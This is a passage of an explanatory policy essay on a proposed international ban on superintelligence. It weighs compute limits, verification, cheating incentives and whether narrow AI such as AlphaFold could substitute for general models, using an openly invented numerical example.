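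A limit on computing power is much clearer than "no superintelligence", but it would restrict developers less as algorithms improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, or 20 times the limit. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third every year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit less than three years later. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would find it far harder to know what a few researchers were working on than to count chips in a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

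### Is narrow AI a good enough substitute?

The strongest armies could give up gas because they had better weapons for the same jobs. If states gave up more general AI, narrow AI would have to replace it in the same way, and how well it could do so depends on what a government wants from AI.

Narrow AI does not have to be as good as superintelligence to replace it for military purposes, because under a mutual ban a country's rivals would have only narrow AI too. Existing systems can recognise targets, steer drones through jamming and search software for flaws. But narrow AI would not satisfy a government that hoped for a decisive advantage.

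For growth and scientific discovery, narrow AI would have to replace more of what states gave up under the ban. Some narrow systems have been extremely valuable. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, helped win its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, and it was trained with far less computing power than MIRI's limit allows. But a laboratory has to build each system for a particular problem, usually with a large set of good data. General models are attractive because they can be used on different problems without this work.

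The earlier example with invented numbers shows how good the substitute would have to be. Suppose the total civilian benefit of AI is worth 50 to each of two equal rivals, and a race leaves each of them 20 worse off. If AI that the ban allows can provide a share *s* of the benefit, each rival loses 50 × (1 − *s*) under the ban. Both prefer the ban when this loss is less than 20, so *s* must be above 60%.

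States might still be tempted to cheat. If being the only state to break the ban is worth an extra 100, as in the nuclear-like case, inspectors would have to catch about 88% of cheaters even when the permitted AI provides 90% of the benefit. Even a very good substitute leaves most of the verification problem unsolved. Fear of losing control would lower the required detection rate, since a cheater would also risk disaster.

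Nobody knows the real value of *s*. China's plans to spread AI through its economy depend largely on systems that already exist, so China might find the substitute fairly good. American companies building huge data centres evidently expect much more revenue from future models than from present ones. They would lose a lot under the ban even if the public lost little, so they would have a strong reason to tell their government that narrow AI is not enough.
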